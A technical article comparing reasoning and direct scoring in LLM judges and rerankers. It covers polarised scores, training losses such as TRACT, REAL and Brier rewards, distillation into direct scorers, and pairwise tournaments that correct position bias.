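A judge that puts all its probability on a single score for each candidate can still rank the candidates well if their scores differ. Reasoning reduced ties between Llama's printed verdicts from 35% to 27% of pairs, but the mean was right on only 60% of the remaining ties, compared with 69% of ties without reasoning. Llama's tie rates and overall accuracy imply that its printed verdicts also got worse on untied pairs, where they were right roughly 77% of the time after reasoning and 84% without it. Lost gradation therefore explains only part of the damage to Llama's rankings.

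The judges in these tests wrote only a short explanation, using one prompt for each task. The results are weaker evidence about models trained to produce long traces.

### Matched rerankers with and without reasoning

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Jedidi and colleagues trained pairs of rerankers from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both rerankers in a pair learned from the same set of about 386,000 labelled query-passage pairs from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. The only difference was that one learned to write a reasoning trace before the label, using traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as examples, while the other learned to write only the label. Each reranker then reordered the top 100 passages from a keyword search. The tests used other MS MARCO queries and BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that need reasoning, such as finding the theorem that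 solves a problem.

They also switched off reasoning in the version trained to reason, by inserting a ready-made trace containing only "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." In another test, they generated eight traces per passage with the 7-billion-parameter version and averaged the scores. The table gives the average NDCG@10, multiplied by 100.

| | MS MARCO, 1.5B | 3B | 7B | BRIGHT, 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
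|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without traces | 61.3 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 19.0 | 24.6 | 31.0 |
| Trained with traces, one trace | 55.9 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 15.6 | 23.6 | 27.8 |
| Trained with traces, reasoning off | 56.7 | 58.3 | 58.8 | 11.6 | 23.4 | 30.8 |
| Trained with traces, average of eight | – | – | 59.2 | – | – | 30.7 |

The direct reranker did better than its reasoning counterpart in all six comparisons. On BRIGHT, the initial keyword search already scored 27.0, helped by search terms that GPT-4 wrote. The two smaller models made that ranking worse whether or not they reasoned, and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model barely improved it.

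On TREC DL19, one of the MS MARCO test sets, the largest model's soft scores show polarisation, meaning that they crowd at the two ends of the scale. The direct reranker and the reasoning reranker both gave about 70% of passages a score below 0.1. The direct reranker scored 11.4% of passages between 0.1 and 0.9 and 19.7% above 0.9, while the reasoning reranker scored almost none in the middle range and 29.0% above 0.9. Switching off the reasoning moved 21.4% of scores into the middle range, and averaging over eight reasoning traces moved about 20% there.

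Polarisation alone doesn't prove that a ranking is worse, because the scores crowded above 0.9 could still be in the right order. An even spread doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. The reranker with its reasoning switched off had nearly twice as many scores in the middle as the direct reranker, but ranked candidates less well.

The stronger evidence is that averaging traces improved the ranking. On BRIGHT, averaging recovered 2.9 of the 3.2 points lost, as one would expect if the uncertainty had moved into the choice of trace. On MS MARCO, it recovered 1.8 of 5.0 points. The reasoning reranker was also worse than the direct one at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones, mainly because it judged too many passages relevant, and averaging hardly changed that.

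### Hiding the answer in the trace

If the verdict's probability is high because the trace has already stated the answer, removing the answer from the trace should make the probability informative again. *The Cost of Reasoning* reports a test of this on vision-language models. The models were answering questions about images rather than judging candidates, but the same mechanism should apply to judges.

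The researchers used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The ratio tracks how fast the error rate falls as the least confident answers are discarded, and is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, first without reasoning and then with it. The agreement scores come from ten sampled answers per question.

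| Questions | Accuracy | Ratio for answer probability | Ratio for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Expert subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| Maths (MathVista) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

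Reasoning made the answer's probability a worse guide to whether the answer was correct on all four sets, including the two where it improved the answers. A version of the model trained to reason got 80.3% of the maths questions right, but the ratio for its answer probability was 0.011, hardly better than chance.

The masking test used the cases in which the final answer appeared in the trace. The researchers replaced every mention of that answer with a placeholder and recomputed its probability as the final answer. As a control, they masked the same number of random tokens instead.

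| Ratio for answer probability | No reasoning | Full trace | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| MathVista | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |

Hiding the answer restored nearly all the lost quality on OK-VQA, but only about a fifth on MathVista. A maths trace can reveal its answer without stating it, as "3 × 4" reveals 12, and masking also damages the calculation. The control masked the same number of tokens but didn't match their positions, so it doesn't rule out that masking any words near the conclusion would help.

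Two other findings fit this explanation. Answers that appeared more often in the trace got higher probabilities, even when they were wrong. Longer traces went with lower confidence, so trace length can't account for the high probabilities.

Agreement between traces mostly still works after reasoning because it doesn't depend on the probability after any one trace. An uncertain model may finish each trace sure of its answer, but its answers will differ between traces. Agreement worked less well on the pet photos, possibly because a model that misreads a photo will often misread it the same way in every trace. When a judge ranks candidates, averaging its scores across traces serves the same purpose as agreement.

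Repeated judgements should also be collected in separate conversations. When the researchers asked the model to reason and answer again with its earlier answers still in the conversation, the probability of the answer rose to nearly 1 after one round, but accuracy did not improve.

### Seven models and three attempted repairs

In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models or better training would remove the disadvantage of reasoning rerankers. They trained seven Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each in a direct version and two reasoning versions. One reasoning version learned from about 380,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, and the other from about 350,000 Gemini 3 Pro traces. They evaluated the models on BRIGHT and two sets of web searches, TREC DL19 and DL20.

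The direct version, which doesn't use reasoning, ranked better in 41 of 42 comparisons. With DeepSeek traces, the reasoning versions trailed by an average of 5.0 points of NDCG@10 on DL19, 5.5 on DL20 and 2.3 on BRIGHT. The gap was largest for the smallest model but was still 3.6 points on DL19 for the largest Qwen3 model. Human raters preferred Gemini's traces to DeepSeek's in 70% of 200 cases, but the rerankers trained on Gemini's traces usually ranked worse. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters also did better without reasoning on all three tests.

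The one exception was Qwen2.5-14B on BRIGHT, where the version with DeepSeek traces scored 22.6 and the direct version 22.1. The difference is small enough to be chance, because when Chen and colleagues trained another 14-billion-parameter model three times without reasoning, its BRIGHT scores had a standard deviation of 0.7. The reasoning version was ahead on both coding sets and two of the three maths sets, and behind on all seven sets of questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Other models did not consistently show this pattern.

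Chen and colleagues then tried to repair the reasoning versions of three Qwen3 models in three ways:

- Reinforcement learning rewarded the model mainly for reaching the correct label.
- A separate scorer read the query, the passage and the finished trace, and produced only the label.
- Training on graded labels taught the model to give a relevance score from 0 to 4 as well as "true" or "false", and the final score averaged the two.

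They emphasise that the gap survived each repair. Their figures also show it shrinking considerably:

| Repair | Average gap before | Average gap after | Results averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 6.2 | 2.0 | Three models on three tests |
| Separate scorer | 6.2 | 3.3 | Three models on three tests |
| Graded labels | 8.4 | 4.9 | Three models on DL19 and DL20 |

For graded labels, the gap after the repair is measured against a direct reranker that was also trained on them. Chen and colleagues write that graded labels improved both versions without narrowing the relative gap, but on DL19 and DL20 the gap narrowed for all three models, though by only 0.2 points in one case.

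Reinforcement learning made the reasoning version at least as accurate as the direct version at classifying passages in eight of nine tests, but the direct version still ranked better in all nine. Some of the ranking differences are small for single training runs, although the smallest probably understates the gap. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning version trailed by only 0.3 points on DL19, but the direct version scored 69.9 in that comparison, below its three-run average of 71.9.

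### Reading the label before and after the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write its label twice, once before the reasoning and once after it. They ranked the passages by the probabilities at each position:

| Score position | DL19 | DL20 | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 72.7 | 69.2 | 22.0 |
| After the reasoning | 68.2 | 66.0 | 19.5 |

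The same model read the same passages and gave the same labels, but its probabilities were a better basis for ranking before it had reasoned. The test doesn't quite isolate the effect of the reasoning, contrary to Chen and colleagues' conclusion, because the second label follows the first label as well as the reasoning. The model may be copying the first label, which would polarise the second score even if the reasoning were harmless. A better control would have the model write the label twice with neutral text in between, or hide the first label when computing the second score.

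Ranking passages by the label the model gave before its reasoning worked about as well as using the ordinary direct version of the same model, which scored 71.2, 69.1 and 23.5. A user can therefore get a direct score and a written explanation from one output if the score comes first, though the explanation can't have influenced that score.

### Why the loss is not inevitable

Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from a bottleneck. The model's internal state h contains a continuous signal about relevance, but the trace t consists of discrete words. If the score has to pass through the words, some of the signal will be lost. The argument resembles the data-processing inequality, a theorem about chains in which each step depends only on the one before. If the true relevance Q affects h, h produces t, and the score s depends only on t, then:

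I(Q; s) ≤ I(Q; t) ≤ I(Q; h)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The score then can't contain more information about relevance than the trace does.

But in a reasoning reranker the score doesn't depend only on the trace. The model can still attend to the query and the passage when it produces the verdict. If x stands for both of them, the score is a function of x and t together, and:

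I(Q; x, t) = I(Q; x)

The two sides are equal because the model produces the trace from x and random sampling, so the trace can't add information about relevance to x or remove any. The trace does change how well the model uses that information, for better or worse. In mathematics, it may reveal a hidden error.

Text can also express fine-grained scores. A trace that ended in "relevance 0.374" would need only a few tokens for the score, and three decimal places could distinguish a thousand levels.

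The separate scorer received the original query and passage as well as the trace, so it could have matched the direct reranker by ignoring the trace, but it trailed by 0.4 to 7.9 points. The scorer seems to have learned to depend on the trace, as one would expect if copying the trace's conclusion was the easiest way to reduce its training loss.

The bottleneck is therefore an empirical finding about models trained in these ways. Chen and colleagues call their account heuristic and did not test training objectives that reward a good ranking or a continuous score. Regression-aware training penalises the distance between the mean score and the correct one, which removes the incentive to copy a conclusion when a graded number would be closer.

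### Where reasoning helps

Small judges often need to reason when they choose between two answers. Wang and colleagues report that on MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B chose the preferred answer 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it. Calling every pair a tie would have scored 50%, so without reasoning the model was systematically picking the worse answer, and much of the difference probably comes from its failure to handle the direct format. Reasoning helped less for Mistral-7B (73.5% with, 65.5% without) and Llama-3.1-8B (80.0% with, 76.5% without).

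Working through the steps can help a judge more when it checks mathematics or code. The table gives the accuracy of the mean on the 1,431 RewardBench pairs that test mathematics and coding.

| Judge | Scoring one answer, after reasoning | Scoring one answer, direct | Choosing between two, after reasoning | Choosing between two, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 88.0% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
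| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 81.9% | 78.3% | 64.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.2% | 77.5% | 63.8% | 50.6% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 61.3% | 77.6% | 69.8% | 44.1% |

Reasoning raised the accuracy of all three small judges by 13 to 26 points when they chose between two answers. But each was even more accurate when it scored the answers one at a time without reasoning. So a short explanation from an untrained judge seems to be a poor way to check maths. Training can change this, since the verifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained to write rationales beat a direct classifier.

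Search results show a weaker version of the same pattern. Jedidi and colleagues found that reasoning helped at all three model sizes on AoPS, the competition-maths part of BRIGHT. It also helped five of the seven models that Chen and colleagues trained on DeepSeek traces, although two of the gains were 0.2 points or less. No trained reranker in either study scored much above 10 on these queries, so the rankings were still poor even when reasoning improved them.

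Reasoning can also make up for a lack of training. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.3 on BRIGHT with reasoning and 11.1 without it, and the smallest Qwen3 model could not follow the instruction to answer directly. The largest Qwen3 model, however, already scored higher on DL19 without reasoning (67.7 versus 58.5). After fine-tuning, both smaller models also scored higher without reasoning.

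### Choosing between reasoning and direct scoring

Direct scoring is the better default when a judge rates candidates one at a time, its probabilities are available, and it can assess the candidates by reading them. Search relevance and general answer quality usually meet these conditions. Direct scoring also uses far fewer tokens. The DeepSeek traces average about 1,150 characters, so writing eight for each of 100 passages would take some 200,000 tokens, while direct verdicts would take about 100.

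Reasoning is worth using when the verdict depends on intermediate work, such as redoing a calculation or following a program's steps. It is also worth trying when a small judge has to choose between two candidates, or when an untrained model can't answer directly. For ranking, the judge should write several traces per candidate, and the user should average the scores. One trace may be enough for a simple decision to accept or reject.

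More reasoning does not necessarily help a judge that orders a whole list at once. GPT-4o ranked lists most accurately when asked for the order directly. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) describes a listwise reranker that kept revisiting decisions it had already made, changing the order slightly and then changing it back. Its developers trained it on shorter reasoning traces of its own because the extra reasoning added computation without improving the ranking.

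Using both methods makes sense when part of a task needs checking and part is a matter of degree. For example, a judge reviewing 20 solutions to a programming problem could first write four traces about each one. The user could sort the solutions by the share of traces that accept them, then use direct scores to order solutions with the same share. None of these studies tested this combination, and it would fail if the traces rejected the best solution, so the user should compare it with each method alone. If the explanation is only for human readers, the judge can give its direct score first and then explain it.

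A small set of labelled candidates can show whether a particular judge ranks better with reasoning, but they should come from the task the judge will perform. With Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning raised the score on one of BRIGHT's coding sets from 14.6 to 21.3 and lowered it on psychology questions from 30.4 to 28.5.

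## Training a judge to give graded scores after reasoning

Judges that rate on a scale usually learn from the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct score. Suppose the correct score is 5, and two judges give it the same probability but put the rest in different places:

| | "1" | "4" | "5" | Mean score | Cross-entropy | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
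| First judge | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 4.60 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Second judge | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 3.40 | 0.51 | 2.56 |

The cross-entropy is −log 0.60 = 0.51 for both judges, so it penalizes a predicted 1 and a predicted 4 equally. The squared error of the mean score is 16 times larger for the second judge.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, cross-entropy would still lead to the right probabilities, and so to the right mean. But every real judge makes some errors, and cross-entropy does not favour small errors over large ones. The squared loss, in turn, can be zero even when the probabilities are wrong. If the correct score is 3, a judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has a mean of 3 and no loss. It therefore makes sense to combine the two losses.

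### TRACT

Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, combined them for judges that reason first. Their loss for one training example is:

loss = λ · (mean score − true score)² − log p(trace, true score)

The second term is ordinary cross-entropy on the trace and the score token. It trains the judge to write traces and keeps some probability on the true score. The weight λ is normally 1. Every training trace ends with "So the overall score is", which makes the score position easy to find.

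Training has two stages:

1. Train a base model on traces and scores that GPT-4 wrote.
2. Have the resulting model write a new trace for every training example. Discard the score it gives, attach the original score instead, and train a fresh copy of the base model on these examples with the same loss.

The second stage is necessary because, in use, the judge reads its own traces rather than GPT-4's. After the first stage, the model's typical error on the training examples was 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's traces but 0.63 when it read its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 both with the traces the model had trained on and with new ones.

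Chiang and colleagues attribute the first gap to the difference between the two kinds of trace. The judge probably also learns to copy the trace's conclusion, which even the squared loss does not discourage when GPT-4's traces agree with their scores. The first-stage model's traces are less reliable, and some that point to a 5 belong to answers whose true score is 4. If half the traces that point to a 5 have a true score of 5 and half have a true score of 4, a mean of 4.5 gives the lowest squared error, so the judge learns to give a graded score even after a confident trace.

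The training data were about 100,000 rated responses from a collection generated by GPT-4. The table shows the correlations between the scores of judges trained from Mistral-7B and the reference scores, averaged over four test sets.

| Loss | Training traces | Score used | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Printed | 0.557 | 0.554 |
| Squared | None | Mean | 0.623 | 0.605 |
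| Combined (first stage only) | GPT-4's | Mean | 0.556 | 0.558 |
| Cross-entropy | Model's own | Printed | 0.521 | 0.512 |
| Cross-entropy | Model's own | Mean | 0.617 | 0.596 |
| Combined (TRACT) | Model's own | Mean | 0.650 | 0.628 |

With GPT-4's traces, training with the combined loss and scoring with the mean did no better than ordinary training with printed scores. Switching to the model's own traces raised the Pearson correlation by 0.094. Among judges trained on their own traces, using the mean instead of the printed score added 0.096, and the squared loss added another 0.033. The judges sampled their printed scores at temperature 1, so random noise explains part of why the printed scores did worse.

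The best alternative to TRACT was a judge trained with the squared loss to score without reasoning. TRACT's correlation was 0.027 higher with Mistral-7B, and its lead was slightly larger with Llama-3.1-8B. For Mistral, almost all of the lead came from two test sets of only 320 responses each. The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, so they do not measure how well either judge ranks candidates for the same prompt.

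Still, reasoning did no harm here, whereas graded labels only narrowed the gap for Chen and colleagues' reasoning rerankers, possibly because those rerankers learned from other models' traces. Neither study applied TRACT's second stage to search.

Starting TRACT's second stage from the first-stage model instead of the base model lowered the Pearson correlation to 0.515. Training first with cross-entropy and then with the squared loss alone damaged the traces, which sometimes ran on without reaching the closing phrase. Sampling more traces per response helped the judge trained with cross-entropy but hardly changed TRACT's results, so TRACT's training seems to already provide some of the benefit of averaging over traces.

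### Rewarding traces that lead to accurate scores

TRACT's second stage imitates every trace the first-stage model wrote, including the poor ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, used reinforcement learning to favour the better ones. The judge samples several traces for each response, and each trace earns:

reward = −(mean score − true score)² + λ · log p(true score after the trace)

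Training makes the traces with above-average rewards more likely. It also adjusts the score probabilities directly, as TRACT does.

The reward uses the mean because a printed score hides differences between traces. Suppose the true score is 5 and two traces both lead to a printed 5, one with a mean of 4.99 and the other with a mean of 4.70. A reward based on the printed score treats them alike, but *REAL*'s reward favours the first. The results with Mistral-7B, all starting from a TRACT judge that the researchers trained themselves, support this choice:

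| Training after TRACT | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.632 | 0.622 |
| Reward for printing the exact score | 0.641 | 0.627 |
| Reward based on the printed score's squared error | 0.634 | 0.626 |
| *REAL* | 0.679 | 0.662 |

Most of the improvement came from better traces. The Pearson correlation was still 0.673 without the direct adjustment of the score probabilities. *REAL* was slightly worse than TRACT on the test set most like the training data (0.932 against 0.939), and all of its gains came from the other three test sets. Averaging ten traces raised *REAL*'s overall correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681.

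### Rewarding honest probabilities

Many datasets record only whether an answer was right or which of two answers someone preferred. Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts on such data tends to push its verdict probabilities towards 0 or 1. Suppose 60% of the candidates that look alike to a judge are correct. Always answering "yes" earns an average reward of 0.60, while answering "yes" 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Training therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1.

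A proper scoring rule avoids this because the best report under it is the true probability. The Brier score is one example. If a candidate is correct with probability p and the judge reports q, the expected penalty is:

p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The judge can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when q = p. At p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.40 for a report of 1. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between the report and the outcome would favour exaggeration, because its expected value is 0.48 for the honest report and 0.40 for a report of 1.

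Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train solvers that state a confidence q after reasoning:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is needed because a solver chooses its own answer and could otherwise avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong one with zero confidence. If a solver's answer has probability p of being right and it reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so its best choice is the answer most likely to be right.

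The logarithmic score is also proper, but it fails in this combination because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong. Either rule can train a judge, because a judge can't change whether the candidate is correct.

The table compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The last two columns show averages over six other question sets.

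| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The new reward reduced accuracy only slightly and made stated confidence informative. Prompting the first model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The benefit for ranking is less clear. On HotpotQA, the first model's token probabilities for its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, better than the trained confidence, though their AUROC fell to 0.60 on the other datasets.

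*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to judges that compare two answers and state the probability that the second is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the training labels, each under a random persona to imitate disagreement between people. One group of judges was trained on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each to reproduce the share of votes for the second answer. Another was trained with reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one label each.

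| | Gemma-2-9B, agreement | Calibration error | Qwen-2.5-7B, agreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, token probabilities | 80.7% | 0.129 | 73.8% | 0.210 |
| Imitating vote shares, no reasoning | 83.1% | 0.097 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
| Imitating vote shares, with reasoning | 82.1% | 0.111 | 81.2% | 0.110 |
| Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.088 | 85.8% | 0.102 |

Agreement means matching the majority of ten Gemini labels. The Brier reward gave the best results and beat the logarithmic reward for both models. But these judges were trained on ten times as many pairs as those that imitated vote shares, and Li and colleagues credit the variety of prompts. The tests also mainly measure how well a small judge predicts Gemini's labels. On PandaLM, which has human labels, the trained Gemma judge matched them 73% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did.

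### Training the probability instead of a printed number

A judge that writes its confidence as text can again give many candidates the same score. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao et al., 2026) found that models trained with the Brier reward still used only a handful of values, often the same ones for right and wrong answers. Sampling the number also adds noise, as sampling a verdict does.

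Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and computes the confidence from their probabilities at a fixed position after the reasoning, using the same formula as a yes/no judge's soft score. Because this confidence varies smoothly with the model's parameters, training can minimise its squared error directly, while a separate reward for correct answers continues to improve the reasoning. They report better accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code than the methods that train a model to write its confidence as text.

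CREDO's training target mixes the outcome of one answer with the success rate of all sampled answers to the same question. This makes the target less noisy but pulls the confidences for that question closer together. In theory, answers to the same question keep their order, because the optimal confidence still rises with an answer's chance of being right. Mixing can, however, change how answers to different questions rank against each other.

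Other successors to Damani and colleagues' method keep the printed number but change what the reward measures. *RL-ARC* (2026) also has the model state its confidence in the reasoning process. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares each stated confidence with the success rate of a group of sampled answers.

Reinforcement learning can also train the probability of the verdict token. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward for models that choose from fixed options without reasoning. The model samples a verdict and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that verdict. A right verdict with a probability of 0.9 earns 0.1, and a wrong one costs 0.9. The average update then reduces the Brier score:

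Σ p(a) · (c(a) − p(a)) · ∇log p(a) = −½ ∇ Σ (p(a) − c(a))²

Here c(a) is 1 if verdict a is right and 0 otherwise, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. In three training runs reported in *SanSi* (2026), a reward of this kind gave an average calibration error of 0.076, compared with 0.093 for supervised training, with nearly the same accuracy. When every candidate has a label, supervised training on the squared error gives the same gradient without the sampling noise. The reward is more useful when feedback exists only for the option the model chose, as when a system runs one of 20 programs and gets no results for the others.

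### Distilling a ranking into a direct scorer

Another approach uses a slow model to train a fast one that scores without writing anything first. *DecisionRank* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for search. Its student model reads the query and up to 100 passages together, with each passage labelled by a different single-token identifier. A passage's score is the logit of its identifier at the first output position, so one pass through the model ranks the whole list.

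The teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, writes out a ranking one passage at a time. The student learns from it in two ways. First, for every pair in which the teacher ranks passage i above passage j, the student minimises a loss that shrinks as its score for i rises above its score for j:

loss = log(1 + exp(s(j) − s(i)))

Pairs that matter more for the top of the ranking get more weight. Second, the student sorts the passages by its current scores, and the teacher assesses the student's choices. Suppose the student gives passages A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. Once A is in first place, these scores imply a 73% chance that B comes next and a 27% chance that C does. If the teacher is shown the same first choice and prefers C next, training raises C's score relative to B's. Unlike the teacher's written rankings, which stay fixed, this feedback changes as the student improves.

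The student trained on 16,000 queries. The table shows NDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for the 8-billion-parameter version. TREC DL and BEIR contain mostly ordinary searches, while BRIGHT and R2MED, a medical benchmark, require more reasoning.

| | TREC DL | BEIR | BRIGHT | R2MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 63.0 | 57.3 | 37.4 | 46.7 |
| Student before training | 47.2 | 47.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| Student, fixed rankings only | 63.4 | 57.4 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
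| Student, both kinds of training | 64.3 | 58.0 | 36.9 | 43.6 |

The student ranked passages better than its much larger teacher on ordinary searches but worse on the two harder benchmarks. Part of its advantage may come from reading all 100 passages at once, while the teacher ranked them in overlapping groups of 20. The student was 16.7 to 24.5 times as fast as DirectRank-8B, a reranker of the same size that writes out its ranking.

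These results do not show that a direct scorer can replace a judge that reasons. Wu and colleagues switched off the teacher's thinking mode, so the student learned from a model that wrote rankings without reasoning first. They also tried ReasonRank-32B, a teacher built for reasoning, but used its thinking mode only to give feedback on the student's choices. They turned thinking off to produce its fixed rankings and the scores they compared with the student's.

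Li and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing distillation from reasoning, because Gemini wrote a brief rationale with each vote. Judges trained to predict Gemini's vote shares directly, without reasoning, agreed with its majority slightly more often than judges trained to reason first. A user with a good reasoning judge could similarly average its scores over many traces and train a direct scorer on the averages, though neither study tested this.

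Distilling a teacher into a scorer keeps the scores graded. The student in *DecisionRank* gives each passage its own logit, and the preferences these logits imply between pairs of passages were better calibrated than the teacher's. But each logit depends on the other passages in the list, so scores from different searches are not comparable.

The student also produces no reasoning to inspect. If it ranks a good passage 40th, a user can't tell whether it missed a key sentence or misunderstood the query. Asking the teacher for an explanation would show how the teacher judges the passage, but the student may have scored it low for another reason.

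## Ranking many candidates with soft scores

The simplest way to rank candidates is to score each one separately and sort the scores. A judge can also compare candidates side by side, which takes more calls. The table shows how many calls each method takes for 20 candidates.

| Method | Judgements for N candidates | For N = 20 | Candidate texts read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort separate scores | N | 20 | 20 | Full ranking |
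| Knockout tournament | N − 1 | 19 | 38 | A winner |
| Compare with three strong candidates | 4N − 6 | 74 | 148 | A winner and a rough order |
| Compare all pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 190 | 380 | Full ranking |

Showing each pair in both orders doubles the counts in the last three rows, and averaging over traces and criteria multiplies the counts in every row. Kwok and colleagues used three criteria and eight repetitions, or 24 evaluations per pair. At that rate, 74 pairs take 1,776 evaluations, while scoring 20 candidates separately would take 480.

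Merge sort needs at most 69 comparisons to order 20 candidates, but cycles in the judge's preferences can make its ordering unreliable. Wang and colleagues therefore count a full ranking as requiring a comparison of every pair.

### Whether comparing pairs is worth the cost

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge scoring one answer at a time has nothing to compare it with, and so gives high scores to plausible but wrong answers. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) tested pairwise comparison in a knockout tournament of eight answers. A small model compared the two answers in each match on several aspects, such as logical soundness, and the answer that won on the majority of aspects advanced. In the alternative method, the same model approved or rejected each answer on the same aspects, and the answer with the most approvals won.

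The knockout beat approvals in all 15 combinations of answering model and task. For GPT-5.2 on AIME problems, it reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for approvals. But when eight answers each get at most five approvals, some must tie, and Guan and Du broke those ties at random. Separate soft scores would have broken many of them using information about the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that comparisons beat soft scores.

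The questions also seem to matter more than the format. When the model voted five times on which answer was better overall, the knockout did worse than separate approvals in nine of ten cases.

### Removing position bias

*DIAL* (2026) treats position bias as a constant b that the judge adds to the log-odds of whichever candidate comes first:

log-odds of preferring A = quality gap + b if A comes first, or quality gap − b if A comes second

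Suppose A is slightly better than B, with a log-odds gap of 0.4, and the position bias b is 2. The judge then prefers A with a probability of 92% when A comes first and 17% when it comes second. Averaging the two log-odds cancels b and gives 60%. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) averages the probabilities instead, which gives 54%. If a judge scores both candidates, each candidate's score should also be averaged over its two positions.

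Estimating b from the overall share of comparisons won by the first answer and subtracting it requires fewer comparisons than swapping, but assumes that the bias is the same across all comparisons. In Guan and Du's tests on HMMT problems, GPT-5-mini picked the first answer in 35% of comparisons between GPT-5.2's answers and in 68% of comparisons between Qwen3-8B's. A correction fitted to one set would have increased the bias on the other.

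The correction may change little for judges that are already fairly consistent. *LCES* (2025), which scores essays from pairwise comparisons, reports that the correction improved agreement with the reference scores in seven of ten combinations of judge and dataset, mostly by less than 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The largest gain, 0.026, was for Mistral-7B, which often changed its choice when the order of the essays changed.

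The order of items in a judge's rubric can affect the ranking even when the judge scores candidates separately. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a fixed rubric order with rankings from a balanced one. The top-ranked answer changed in 21–38% of cases even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the paper.

### The Probabilistic Pivot Tournament

Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by matching every candidate against a few strong ones, called pivots. Each comparison divides one point of credit between two candidates according to their soft scores. The tournament has four steps:

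1. **Ring pass.** Arrange the candidates in a random circle and compare each with the next. Every candidate appears once in first position and once in second, so position bias roughly cancels.
2. **Choice of pivots.** Average each candidate's credit from its two comparisons. The k candidates with the highest averages become pivots.
3. **Pivot rounds.** Compare every other candidate with every pivot, and the pivots with each other.
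4. **Normalised wins.** Divide each candidate's total credit by its number of comparisons, and select the highest average.

The number of pairs is:

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

For 20 candidates and 3 pivots, this is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 pairs, or 39% of the 190 possible pairs. The true number is 68 to 70, because the algorithm skips the four to six pairs involving pivots that it has already compared in the ring.

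This method saves few comparisons when the set of candidates is small. For five candidates and two pivots, the formula gives 12 pairs, but removing repeats leaves eight or nine of the ten possible pairs. With three candidates, the ring already contains every pair.

Kwok and colleagues tested the method on 20 runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench V2. They compared it with *V1*, which matches candidates with similar records and gives more weight to wins by a large margin.

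| Selection method | Pairs compared | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52.6% |
| *V1* | 4,200 | 65.6% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| All pairs | 13,111 | 67.4% |

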